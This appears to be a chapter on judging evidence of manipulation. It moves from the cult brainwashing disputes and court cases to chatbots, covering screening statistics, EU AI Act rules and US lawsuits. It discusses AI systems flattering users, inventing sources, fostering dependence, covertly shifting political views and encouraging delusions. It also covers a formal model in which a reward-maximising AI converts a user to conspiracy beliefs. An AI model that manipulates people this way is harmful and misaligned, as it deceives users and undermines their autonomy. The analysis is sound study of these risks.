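From the 1970s onwards, American courts and psychologists faced a similar problem of proof. Parents and former members accused new religious movements of brainwashing recruits, but usually nobody had recorded what the recruits believed beforehand. The accusation rested on the theory of coercive persuasion, which holds that sustained social pressure can override a person's ability to choose their beliefs. There was good evidence that some groups deceived people, but researchers never agreed on whether recruits had lost the ability to choose, or on how to tell.

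### Prisoners in Korea and China

During the Korean War, some American prisoners seemed to adopt their captors' politics. Edward Hunter, a journalist and CIA operative who published *Brainwashing in Red China* in 1951, thought sophisticated techniques had overpowered the prisoners' free will. A federal judge in California reviewed this history in *United States v. Fishman* (1990) and traced the scientific work to two books from 1961, Robert Lifton's *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* and Edgar Schein's *Coercive Persuasion*.

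Schein argued that captors intensify a prisoner's own worries and then offer a way to relieve them. He thought the same process could happen wherever physical, social or psychological forces stop someone from leaving. Lifton listed the features of what he called a totalist environment, such as control over communication and constant confession. Barker (1986) says in *Religious Movements* that later writers who saw members of new religions as helpless victims generally followed that list.

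Lifton and Schein both studied few people. Richardson (1993), in *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions*, notes that Lifton had 40 subjects and described only 11 in detail, while Schein's original work drew on 15 American civilians who had returned from prison in China. On Richardson's reading, the techniques mostly produced short-term compliance. Lasting conversions seem to have been rare. Of the several thousand American prisoners who survived the Korean War, 21 refused to go home, and some of them may have feared punishment for collaborating.

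The judge in *Fishman*, however, wrote that Lifton and Schein had found coercive persuasion "remarkably effective". The two descriptions conflict less if one refers to behaviour and the other to lasting belief. A prisoner who signs a false confession has changed his behaviour, but only later evidence could show whether he believed it after his release.

### The case against the new religions

The psychologist Margaret Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe extended the theory to groups that didn't hold people captive, arguing that persuasion could overcome free will without physical force. Richardson reports that supporters of this view considered psychological pressure even more effective than physical coercion. The public became more receptive to the theory after November 1978, when over 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown in Guyana.

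The Supreme Court of California's *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988) contains a detailed version of the argument. David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, and Tracy Leal, a 19-year-old student, sued the Unification Church, which the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon had founded. No trial had tested their account, but it illustrates each step:

1. The group deceived them. Recruiters approached Molko at a San Francisco bus stop in January 1979 and told him they had no religious connection. He learned who they were only on his twelfth day of continuous group activity. Leal waited 22 days, although she had asked directly whether they were "Moonies", a common nickname for church members.
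2. It isolated them. Both went to a rural camp that the group presented as a place to relax. Exercise, lectures and discussions filled Molko's days, and a member accompanied him even to the bathroom.
3. They became dependent on it. The group provided for Molko's needs and taught him that his parents were agents of Satan. When his parents flew in for a week, he saw them for only a few hours, always with members present.
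4. They changed quickly. By early April, Molko was ready to sell flowers for the church and had given it $6,000.
5. They later regretted it. Deprogrammers whom the parents had hired abducted Molko and Leal, who then gave up their membership and sued.

Singer and the psychiatrist Samuel Benson examined Molko and Leal and concluded that the church's techniques had left them unable to exercise their own will, even after they learned the truth. The case depended on this inference because, as the church pointed out, both had known its identity before they formally joined.

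### How few joined and how many left

If the techniques were this powerful, most people who went through them should have joined. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), the sociologist Eileen Barker describes following more than 1,000 people who attended Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. A 1984 review of her book in The Spectator reports that 10% of the guests joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. By those figures, roughly 60% of those who joined left voluntarily within two years, or somewhat fewer if some stayed as part-time members.

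A study by the psychiatrist Marc Galanter, *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), found almost the same recruitment rate among 104 guests at a 21-day series of workshops in the United States. After the first two days, 71% dropped out, and only 9% eventually joined. The joiners felt no closer to the group than the late dropouts did and accepted its teachings no more, but they had weaker personal ties outside it. This could mean that isolated people are easier to manipulate, or that people with few friends have more reason to join a friendly group. The comparison is also fragile because only about nine people joined.

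These figures refute the claim, which some parents had heard, that the techniques were almost irresistible and irreversible. But the workshops may still have had an effect. If 5% of similar people would have joined after an honest invitation and an ordinary meeting, then by the formula used for Ann's aspirin, the workshops caused at least half of the conversions (1 − 5 ÷ 10). If 10% would have joined anyway, the workshops might have caused none. Neither study had a comparison group that could settle this.

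Barker's figures may also be a poor guide to Molko's experience. The Spectator describes her guests as volunteering for a "Unification workshop", so many of them probably knew more than Molko did when he boarded the van.

In *The Blacklisting of a Concept*, the Rutgers sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that the critics had dismissed a hypothesis they should have tested. *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association* (Amitrani and Di Marzio, 2000) quotes his view that "the jury is still out". Zablocki's version of the theory is mainly about how groups keep committed members by making it psychologically hard to leave. Recruitment only gives a group the opportunity to do this. The number of guests who walk away from a weekend workshop would then be weak evidence about someone who has belonged for ten years.

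This version can be tested by checking whether long-standing members leave less often than members of equally demanding organisations that don't use the suspected methods. Barker later found that a large majority of the first generation born into the Unification Church had left it. This is some evidence that long exposure doesn't give a group a permanent hold over people, though leaving may still have been very hard.

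### Other objections

In *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy*, Anthony attacked the evidence behind a proposal by Richard Delgado, a law professor who wanted courts to hold one-sided hearings on whether to confine a convert for 30 days of deprogramming. The proposal required distinguishing groups that brainwash from groups that don't, and Delgado presented his sources as a scholarly consensus. Anthony found that they included a popular book by journalists, testimony, often unsworn, to a state senate committee, and an article by a doctor whose son had twice been kidnapped from the Hare Krishna movement by deprogrammers. Hardly any came from reputable social science journals. Anthony also pointed out that the effects of new religions on mental health varied enormously from group to group, so evidence about one group was a weak basis for confining a member of another.

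In *Constructing Cultist "Mind Control"*, Robbins saw the theory as a cover for other conflicts, in which new movements threatened established norms, groups and institutions. This may explain why the accusation was popular, but people who had a hidden motive for making it could still have been right.

Richardson raises more objections, some stronger than others. He points out that many people sought out new religions because they were curious or idealistic, which weakens the claim that they were passive victims. He also cites research finding that membership often reduced distress and drug use, but a good outcome doesn't prove that the recruiters used honest means. The objection that many recruits were well educated is also weak, unless education protects people from this kind of influence.

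His objection about regret is more serious. People who had been deprogrammed often accepted the deprogrammers' explanation of what had happened to them, including the belief that the group had brainwashed them, so their testimony was partly a product of the intervention. Barker's 1986 review reports that, in several studies, people who left on their own condemned their former groups considerably less than people who had been deprogrammed. It adds that accounts of joining and leaving become more selective over time, much as people in experiments misremember their old attitudes.

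### What the American Psychological Association decided

In 1983 the American Psychological Association agreed to set up a task force on Deceptive and Indirect Methods of Persuasion and Control, or DIMPAC, with Singer as its chair. Before the task force had finished, the Association joined a brief in the *Molko* case. The brief, filed on 10 February 1987, said that the scientific community did not accept coercive persuasion as an explanation for membership of new religions. Singer and others complained that the Association was prejudging its task force, and on 24 March the Association asked to withdraw from the brief. It later explained that its reasons were procedural and that it had never rejected the brief as inaccurate.

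The American Psychological Association responded to the task force in its *Memorandum* (1987), dated 11 May. The Association's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology refused to accept the task force's report, saying that it lacked "scientific rigor" and was not even-handed or critical enough for the Association to approve. The board told the task force's members not to imply that the Association supported their views. It added that it did not have "sufficient information" to take a position on the issue.

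The board enclosed two outside reviews. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi wrote that "brainwashing" was not a recognised theoretical concept and explained nothing. He also wrote that psychologists knew little about persuasion techniques of any kind and should admit it. Jeffrey Fisher thought the report was biased and drew conclusions its evidence didn't support. He noted that the task force had to work without good data, and said investigators should assess each supposed cult separately.

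People still disagree about what the Association rejected. Introvigne, in *Liar, Liar*, argues that it rejected the theory itself, because the report stated the theory faithfully and the reviewers attacked its central concept. On his reading, the issue on which the board took no position was unethical persuasion more broadly. Amitrani and Di Marzio argue that the board rejected only a badly argued report and left the theory open. They also report that someone at a legal deposition once handed a task force member a copy of the memo without its last paragraph.

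The second reading fits the memo's wording better. The board called the report unacceptable and said that the board itself lacked the information to take a position. The harsher statements about brainwashing were the reviewers' own opinions. Even Introvigne, who directs a research centre that opposes brainwashing theories, says that the Association has no continuing policy on the subject. But the board did not endorse those theories by leaving the question open. Singer and Ofshe sued the Association and several scholars, alleging a conspiracy to discredit them, and judges dismissed their cases in 1993 and 1994.

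### Two court rulings

The courts in *Molko* and *Fishman* were answering different questions, though the cases are often treated as opposites. In *Molko*, a lower court had ruled for the church without a trial, and the Supreme Court of California had to decide whether there was anything for a jury to consider. It noted that respected authorities disagreed about whether brainwashing existed. That disagreement was enough to make it a question for trial, so the court didn't try to resolve it.

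The justices ruled 6 to 1 that the fraud claims could proceed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*. They also revived the claims for emotional distress and for the return of Molko's $6,000, but not the claims for false imprisonment. The church argued that the constitutional protection of religion barred the fraud claims. The court replied that the law protects religious belief absolutely, but can regulate conduct such as concealing a group's identity to recruit people. It contrasted this with a 1977 case in which parents had won temporary custody of their adult children to deprogramme them. An appeals court had overturned those custody orders because they penalised the children for beliefs they still held.

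In *Fishman*, the government prosecuted Steven Fishman for fraudulently obtaining settlement money from shareholder lawsuits. He pleaded insanity and wanted Singer and Ofshe to testify that the Church of Scientology's influence had contributed to his state of mind. The court required an expert's theory to be generally accepted in its field. Each side submitted statements from reputable psychologists and sociologists, and the judge concluded that the theory was not generally accepted. The same kind of expert disagreement that had helped Molko get a trial therefore counted against Fishman.

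The judge compared a harmless beggar with a mugger holding a knife. Only some people give money to the beggar, but nearly everyone obeys the mugger. Researchers can observe that difference in behaviour, but they can't observe free will directly. The judge found no agreement on whether persuasion without force could take away free will, or on how to measure the loss. He excluded Ofshe's testimony entirely. He let Singer describe her examination of Fishman and give an opinion on his mental state, but she could not base that opinion on her theory of thought reform.

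The judge relied partly on the rejection of the DIMPAC report, which he dated to October 1988, although the memo is from May 1987. He only had to decide whether the theory was generally accepted, so neither that mistake nor the dispute over the memo's meaning undermines his ruling, and the ruling did not establish that the theory was false.

Other courts were also wary of claims that didn't involve physical force. In 1988 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a trial judge should not have let Singer testify that transcendental meditation had brainwashed someone. In 1989 a California appeals court rejected Robin George's claim that the Hare Krishna movement had brainwashed her so that she couldn't leave. *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the *Molko* ruling required her to show physical restraint and that she could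 not. The appeals court in *State v. Luff* later cited *US v. Fishman* when it upheld a decision to exclude expert testimony.

The idea has nonetheless returned in other areas of law. Religion Watch's *Brainwashing's second act still targeting religion* (2026) summarises Introvigne and Marco Respinti's argument that brainwashing theories now influence how authorities interpret human-trafficking laws. Both have long criticised such theories, so their account is better evidence that the dispute continues than of how often courts accept the idea.

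### Lessons for evidence

A theory of manipulation has to specify what would count against it. If it counts joining a group as evidence that brainwashing worked, refusing as evidence that someone resisted it, and leaving as evidence that it wore off, no result could disprove it. Ana's sister could avoid this problem by writing down, before anyone reads the chat logs, what would lead her to drop the accusation against the chatbot. She might drop it if neighbours who never used a chatbot had become just as suspicious of the water company, or if the chatbot had consistently given Ana accurate evidence on both sides.

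Disliking a belief is also no evidence of how someone acquired it. Barker's 1986 review describes a survey, taken in Washington, D.C., two months after Jonestown, that included an invented cult in a list of religious movements. One in ten people claimed to have heard of it, and over a quarter had an unfavourable opinion of it. Richardson cites a Nevada survey in which 30% of people agreed that it takes brainwashing to make someone join a religious cult. If many jurors start from that assumption, they may take a convert's strange beliefs as proof of brainwashing before they hear how the convert was recruited.

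Ana's family could test their complaint by imagining that the same conversations had made her trust the water company more. If they wouldn't have complained in that case, they are objecting to her conclusion and not to the chatbot's methods.

The choice of witnesses can also decide the result. Of every 1,000 people at workshops like those in London, about 900 never joined, 60 joined and left, and 40 were still full-time members after two years. Interviewing only current or former members would miss the 900 who never joined. Many current members had reason to defend the church, while former members had reason to criticise it, especially if deprogrammers or lawyers had introduced them to the interviewer.

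Barker reduced this problem by getting a full list of British members and choosing people from it at random. BRIN, a catalogue of data on British religion, lists 224 members and 217 workshop guests among those who completed her questionnaires. Researchers' own accounts can still be open to doubt. The Unification Church sponsored academic conferences that Barker and others attended, although she had independent funding for her study.

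Investigators of AI manipulation must similarly choose whose accounts to rely on. People who contact a journalist about a harmful chatbot are unlikely to be typical users, and neither are those who rate its answers highly. Someone who stopped using it after a day because it seemed pushy may not appear in either group.

Finally, an investigator should prove the process separately from its outcome. For the purposes of the appeal, the church conceded that its members had knowingly misrepresented its identity to Molko and Leal to draw them in. Understanding this deception did not require a theory of free will, but it was much harder to show that Molko could no longer refuse by the time he learned the truth. Even Introvigne accepts that some new religions recruit through serious misrepresentation, which he distinguishes from brainwashing.

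In Ana's case, the invented court record corresponds to the recruiters' lie. An investigator can show that the chatbot produced it, then separately examine whether it changed her belief. Claiming that the chatbot had taken over her mind would add a premise that is much harder to prove.

### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

Constant affirmation is the clearest similarity. The Spectator's review says that workshop hosts never left guests alone and kept complimenting them. Barker was told in Liverpool that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". The reviewer thought these methods worked, but not very well. A chatbot that praises Ana's insight every evening does something similar, and can do so without tiring.

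Dependence is another similarity, since some users in the five-day study of relationship advice became less comfortable asking other people for help. That is a much smaller change than moving into a commune, but Galanter's finding about weak outside ties suggests that investigators should ask whom else a user talks to.

Ana's chatbot has no group of believers around it, so she can disagree with it without opposing a roomful of people, and she can leave without losing all her friends. It can't control her sleep, meals or transport, and she can close the app and go to work. The court in *Fishman* thought that even a religious group's pressure was too far from physical force for experts to agree that it removed free will. A chatbot alone is further still from physical force, so it would be harder to argue that it can remove free will.

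Chatbots are also easier to study because researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to different versions of one. Nobody ran such an experiment to compare Molko's camp with an otherwise similar one that had honest recruiters.

The records of AI conversations are also better. Molko and Leal had to reconstruct months of conversations from memory after their deprogramming. In *Fishman*, the two sides disagreed about when the influence began. The defence said Fishman had joined Scientology in 1979. The government said he had joined in 1986, by which time he had committed most of the alleged fraud. A complete chat log would give the date of Ana's first conversation and the exact words of every later one. But it would not include what her neighbours told her, and she or the company might have deleted it.

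## How much evidence should be required before acting

The more harm a mistaken response would do, the more evidence it should require. Weak evidence of manipulation can justify sending a user a private message suggesting that she check a chatbot's claim about her water company, but not fining the chatbot's maker. Even near-certainty that the chatbot manipulated her would not by itself justify confining her.

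A simple formula captures the reasoning. Suppose that acting does an amount of good *G* if the chatbot really manipulated the person, and an amount of harm *H* if it didn't. Acting does more good than harm on average when the probability of manipulation is above this threshold:

minimum probability = *H* ÷ (*H* + *G*)

If a correct warning does 99 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, a probability of just over 1% that the warning is correct is enough to justify it. If a mistaken intervention does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the probability that it is correct has to exceed 90%. Nobody can measure the good and the harm precisely, and this calculation also ignores who receives each.

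### Screening a million users

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company tests a million users for signs of manipulation, and that its chatbot has manipulated 1,000 of them. The test catches 80% of those people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Manipulated | Not manipulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 49,950 | 50,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 949,050 | 949,250 |

Only 800 of the 50,750 alarms, or 1.6%, are correct. The test is fairly accurate, but people the chatbot hasn't manipulated outnumber those it has by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

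Suppose an investigator reads a flagged user's transcripts and finds something that is 20 times more likely if the chatbot manipulated them than if it didn't. The 20 is also invented. Before the transcripts were read, the odds that the alarm was correct were 800 to 49,950, or about 0.016. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of about 0.32, which is a probability of 0.32 ÷ 1.32, or about 24%. About three out of four people with both an alarm and a suspicious transcript would still not have been manipulated.

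The transcript has to provide evidence independent of the test. If the test flagged people because the chatbot flattered them, finding the same flattery in the transcript adds no new evidence. A factor of 20 may also be too high. The detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained to recognise exploitative replies were right 79% of the time. If such a detector were equally accurate on honest and exploitative conversations, a positive result would multiply the odds by only 0.79 ÷ 0.21, or 3.8, raising the probability from 1.6% to about 6%.

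Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more cases. If the test caught all 1,000 manipulated users, 2% of its alarms would be correct. If it still caught 800 but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of users who weren't manipulated, 44% of its alarms would be correct. But a stricter threshold usually misses more real cases.

The same test is much more informative when people already have reason to worry about someone. A positive result is 16 times as likely for a manipulated user as for one who hasn't been manipulated (80% ÷ 5%). If Ana's sister had separate evidence that made the probability of manipulation one in three, a positive result would raise it to 89%.

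### From a private notice to forced intervention

The table lists six possible responses, starting with the mildest, and who is harmed by acting wrongly. If the manipulation was real and nobody acts, most of the harm falls on the person the chatbot manipulated.

| Response | Evidence that would suffice | Who bears a mistaken response |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice to the user | One alarm, if the notice claims no more than the alarm supports | The user, who may worry or distrust a harmless tool |
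| Offer of counter-arguments | An alarm and a false or one-sided claim in the transcript | The user, who may lose time or come to doubt a sound belief |
| Company investigation | Alarms or complaints that cluster around one version of the chatbot | The company, and users whose conversations its staff read |
| Regulator's finding | Instructions, transcripts or tests that reveal a manipulative technique and likely serious harm | The company, and users who lose a useful feature |
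| Damages in court | Proof that wrongful conduct more likely than not caused this person's loss | The company, if it pays for harm it didn't cause |
| Intervention against the person's will | Clear evidence of serious danger and of inability to decide for themselves | The person, who loses their freedom |

If the company relied on the screening test alone, it would send about 62 mistaken notices for every correct one. Telling all those people that a chatbot had manipulated them would be alarming and usually false. But a notice telling Ana that a court record doesn't appear in any public database would be accurate whether or not anyone had manipulated her. A notice worded this way does less harm if the company is wrong about the manipulation, so the company needs less evidence before sending it.

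Offering counter-arguments requires somewhat more evidence because it is also an attempt to influence someone. A company that chose which of its users' beliefs to challenge could steer people while claiming to protect them, so Ana should be able to decline the counter-arguments.

An investigation can start from a pattern across many users, even if no individual case is strong. If the chatbot had manipulated nobody, the invented test would flag about 50,000 of the million users. It flags 50,750, an excess that chance alone would rarely produce. But a false-alarm rate of 5.075% instead of 5% would produce the same total, and few companies will know their error rate that exactly. Comparing these users with others randomly assigned to a different version of the chatbot would avoid this problem, because the test's error rate should be about the same in both groups.

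American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so the 24% probability of manipulation from the alarm and transcript would fall well short. A second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the transcript would raise that probability to 86%, but Ana would still have to prove that the manipulation caused her a loss.

Proof of manipulation does very little, however, to justify forced intervention. Doctors have grounds to intervene when someone is in immediate danger and can't make decisions, whether the cause is a chatbot, an illness or a lack of sleep. A manipulated belief is no better a reason than any other mistaken belief to confine someone who is safe and able to decide. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled that states need at least "clear and convincing" evidence to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will.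 That standard is higher than the one for ordinary lawsuits for damages, and it applies to the person's condition, not to how they acquired their beliefs.

### What European law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI only where a technique materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. For Ana, such a decision could be giving her savings to a fraudulent campaign.

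The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set a fairly low standard of proof for that distortion. Following consumer law, a regulator needs enough evidence that the technique is likely to change behaviour, or capable of it, but doesn't have to show that anyone's behaviour has already changed. The regulator normally considers the average member of the group that the system affects, but can examine a specific person's case when the manipulation is personalised. The guidelines also cite a consumer-law ruling that accurate information can mislead if a business presents it in a distorting way. A chatbot that mentioned only the water company's three late test results might therefore be using a deceptive technique.

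Other parts of the guidelines are harder to satisfy:

- The harm must be significant. Regulators consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.
- The company must have been able to foresee it. If a user becomes depressed because of events in their life that the company couldn't know about, the resulting harm doesn't count.
- An accidental falsehood may not be a deceptive technique. The Commission makes allowance for AI systems that invent facts by mistake, provided that the company has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

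Ana's invented court record might therefore fall outside the ban if it was an isolated error. The ban doesn't require intent, so flattery the chatbot learned in training would be harder to excuse, unless it was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the guidelines came out two days later and are not binding. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority, so Ana could complain without a baseline. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

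There has been little enforcement so far. Member states had until August 2025 to designate their authorities, but by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission about their single contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. In August 2026 the Commission gained separate powers over general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie most chatbots. It can now evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission counts "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks its AI rules cover, according to the Associated Press story *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026).

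In the first test of these rules, the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked into outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. No penalty under the manipulation ban appears to have become public by early December 2026, so nobody knows how much evidence a regulator will require in practice.

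### What the lawsuits allege and what courts have found

In the United States, families have sued chatbot companies over deaths, suicide attempts and delusions. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records published by an app maker, no court had found a company liable for any such death or injury by 25 October 2026.

The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI in 2024, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. According to Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represented her, the complaint alleges that his death was the predictable result of months of manipulation by the app's characters. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to continue. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy, so the ruling did not establish that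 the app caused the death.

The ruling did make it easier to sue over a chatbot's design. Moen reports that the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also declined, at that point, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a trial. After the May 2025 ruling, law professor Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that nobody yet knew how such lawsuits would end, and that early victories might give plaintiffs "false hope" or plaintiffs' lawyers might overrun the AI industry.

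Plaintiffs in later cases try to prove causation in several ways, and courts have yet to test their evidence. One way is to compare the person before and after using the chatbot. A North Carolina couple allege that Google's Gemini chatbot, on a school laptop, drew their "once-healthy" 13-year-old daughter into a dangerous obsession, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Their baseline is their own description of her earlier health. School and medical records from that time would be stronger evidence than memory, but they still couldn't show how she would have developed without the chatbot.

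A man with bipolar disorder claims instead that ChatGPT worsened delusions he already had. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that he blames a lack of safeguards. His medical history could provide an unusually good baseline, but his illness might have caused the same episode without ChatGPT. If his earlier episodes were clearly shorter or milder, records of them could help show that ChatGPT contributed, though episodes also vary for other reasons.

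Some complaints rely on what the chatbot wrote. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) reports on a suit over the suicide of an Alabama woman, in which the family's side alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her religious delusions. If the message in that headline is authentic, it is strong evidence that the chatbot endorsed a delusion, but weaker evidence that she would have survived if the chatbot had challenged it.

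Companies can also argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. A woman sued OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A court could accept that defence without deciding whether the conversations influenced him.

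### Influence too small to prove in one person

Strict standards of evidence protect companies and users from false accusations, but they can also leave real influence unaddressed. Suppose a chatbot with 10 million users covertly raises support for a policy among its users from 50% to 51%, and pushes nobody the other way. It has changed 100,000 minds, which could decide a close election.

None of the 100,000 people whose minds the chatbot changed could prove it individually. Of the policy's 5.1 million supporters, 5 million would have supported it anyway, so the probability that the chatbot changed any particular supporter's mind is about 2%. If every supporter sued with no other evidence, all of them would lose, including those 100,000.

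The company could detect the influence easily. If it gave randomly chosen users a version without the covert arguments and surveyed 50,000 people from each group, it would have about a nine in ten chance of finding a 1-point difference. That evidence would be enough to justify changing the chatbot.

The European ban may not cover an AI system that has a tiny influence on each of millions of voters. The European Commission takes the number of people harmed into account, but says the effect on each individual must still be "material and significant", and it excludes minor influence on behaviour. The rules on systemic risks from general-purpose models may suit this case better, since they concern a model's wider effects.

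### Acting on what the system does

When an AI system may have influenced many people, investigators should judge the system's behavior instead of trying to prove that each user's beliefs or values changed. They can read its instructions, examine samples of its conversations and audit its answers. None of this requires a private record of what millions of people believe. The usual remedy is to change the software, which also protects people whom a screening test would miss. If the investigators are wrong, the company can restore the old version.

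The American states suing OpenAI have taken a related approach. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight attorneys general filed suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the chatbots' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. The main accusation depends mostly on what OpenAI told the public and whether it was true, so the states may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT changed any particular person's beliefs.

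One objection is that judging conduct could punish tactics that have no effect. In the Google DeepMind experiments, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, so banning them might protect few people. Regulators could also call an argument manipulative because they disliked its conclusion. Companies might respond by making chatbots refuse to discuss politics, and users would then lose honest arguments too.

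Because of these risks, the response should also depend on the evidence about conduct. An invented source or a hidden instruction to mislead should be enough for an order to stop, because users lose nothing of value when the deception ends. A large fine should also require evidence that the tactic was likely to do harm, preferably from a randomised comparison. Regulators should apply the same rule whichever side the chatbot argues for, and should not act against open, accurate persuasion, even when it works.

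A finding about the chatbot's conduct could lead to a fix and give Ana a good reason to recheck what the chatbot had told her. But it would not show whether the chatbot had changed her own mind, so she would still need individual evidence to claim damages.

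## What undoing a change of values would mean

Ana can check a changed belief about her water company against test results, but if a chatbot has changed her values, she can't test how forgiving she should be. Someone who wants to help her could aim for the value she held before, the value she would hold now if she had never used the chatbot, or whatever she endorses once she knows how it influenced her. They could also try only to restore her ability to reconsider, without aiming for a particular value. Each aim goes wrong in some cases, but telling her what happened and leaving the choice to her does the least damage.

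A helper can start with values that depend partly on facts. Kanwal and Tran (2026) report in *Constructive Alignment* that, in their earlier research, correcting students' mistaken theories about education changed what the students wanted from it. They propose that AI systems help correct such factual errors, but not moral disagreements. The hard cases are changes in values that remain after a person has the facts right.

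### Four people whose values changed

Suppose that good records have already established what happened to four people:

- Ana has become harsher. She used to sympathise with people who keep quiet about wrongdoing because they fear losing their jobs. The chatbot praised her whenever she condemned someone and told her that forgiveness made her complicit. Unlike the participants in the Hong Kong experiment on moral judgements, who rated single scenarios, she now judges everyone this way. She has stopped speaking to a neighbour who works for the water company.
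- Ben never thought much about animals until a chatbot invented stories about cruelty at a local farm. He has since learned that the stories were false, but he still cares about animals and is glad that he does.
- Chiara's parents taught her that a wife must obey her husband, and punished her for questioning it. A chatbot used guilt and flattery to make her value her independence.
- Dev started using a chatbot at 17 and is now 23. He cares less about status and more about helping others, as people often do when they get older. The chatbot had nothing to do with it.

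| Aim of the remedy | Ana | Ben | Chiara | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier value | More forgiving | Loses a value he endorses | Obedience | Becomes 17 again |
| Value without the AI | Probably more forgiving | Probably indifferent to animals | Probably obedience | No change |
| Value endorsed after disclosure | Uncertain | Keeps caring about animals | Her decision | No manipulation to disclose |
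| Ability to reconsider | May stay harsh | May keep or drop the value | Her decision, if she has real alternatives | Already has it |

### A formal version of the problem

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty mathematically. Engineers usually train an AI system to maximise a fixed reward function, which scores how good each outcome is for the user. In the paper's model, the user's reward function can change over time, including through the AI's own actions.

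In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his current preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. He then scores each further one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him three is better, because the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, measured by his preferences at each moment, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. An AI that maximises only his final approval will convert him even if it plans just one step ahead.

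Training the AI on Bob's initial preferences would protect him, but only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he started out as a conspiracy theorist and later lost interest, the AI would try to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They compare eight objectives and find that each either risks influence the person wouldn't want or is too cautious to be useful. The most careful one allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, this means the AI can only do nothing.

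They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. Suppose the AI offers Bob exercise classes, which he dreads at first, enjoys once he is in the habit, and dreads again after a break. Many people would then want the AI to persist. The scores can't show which changes are legitimate, so a helper also has to look at how the change came about.

### Returning to the earlier value

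A baseline record of a person's values gives a clear target for undoing a change, but a single answer may not represent those values well. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two invented patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When the same pair of patients came up again, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some people seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others seemed to vary at random. Averaging several answers would reduce the random variation, but it wouldn't show whether the earlier or the later way of deciding was better.

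A deeper problem is that Chiara's earlier value may itself be a product of pressure. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to describe what he called adaptive preferences. The fox can't reach the grapes, so he decides they are sour. People may likewise stop wanting what they can't have, without noticing that their circumstances have changed their wishes. If Chiara accepted obedience because resistance was hopeless, her former contentment is a poor reason to restore that value. Elster argued that developing one's own wants can be worth some frustration.

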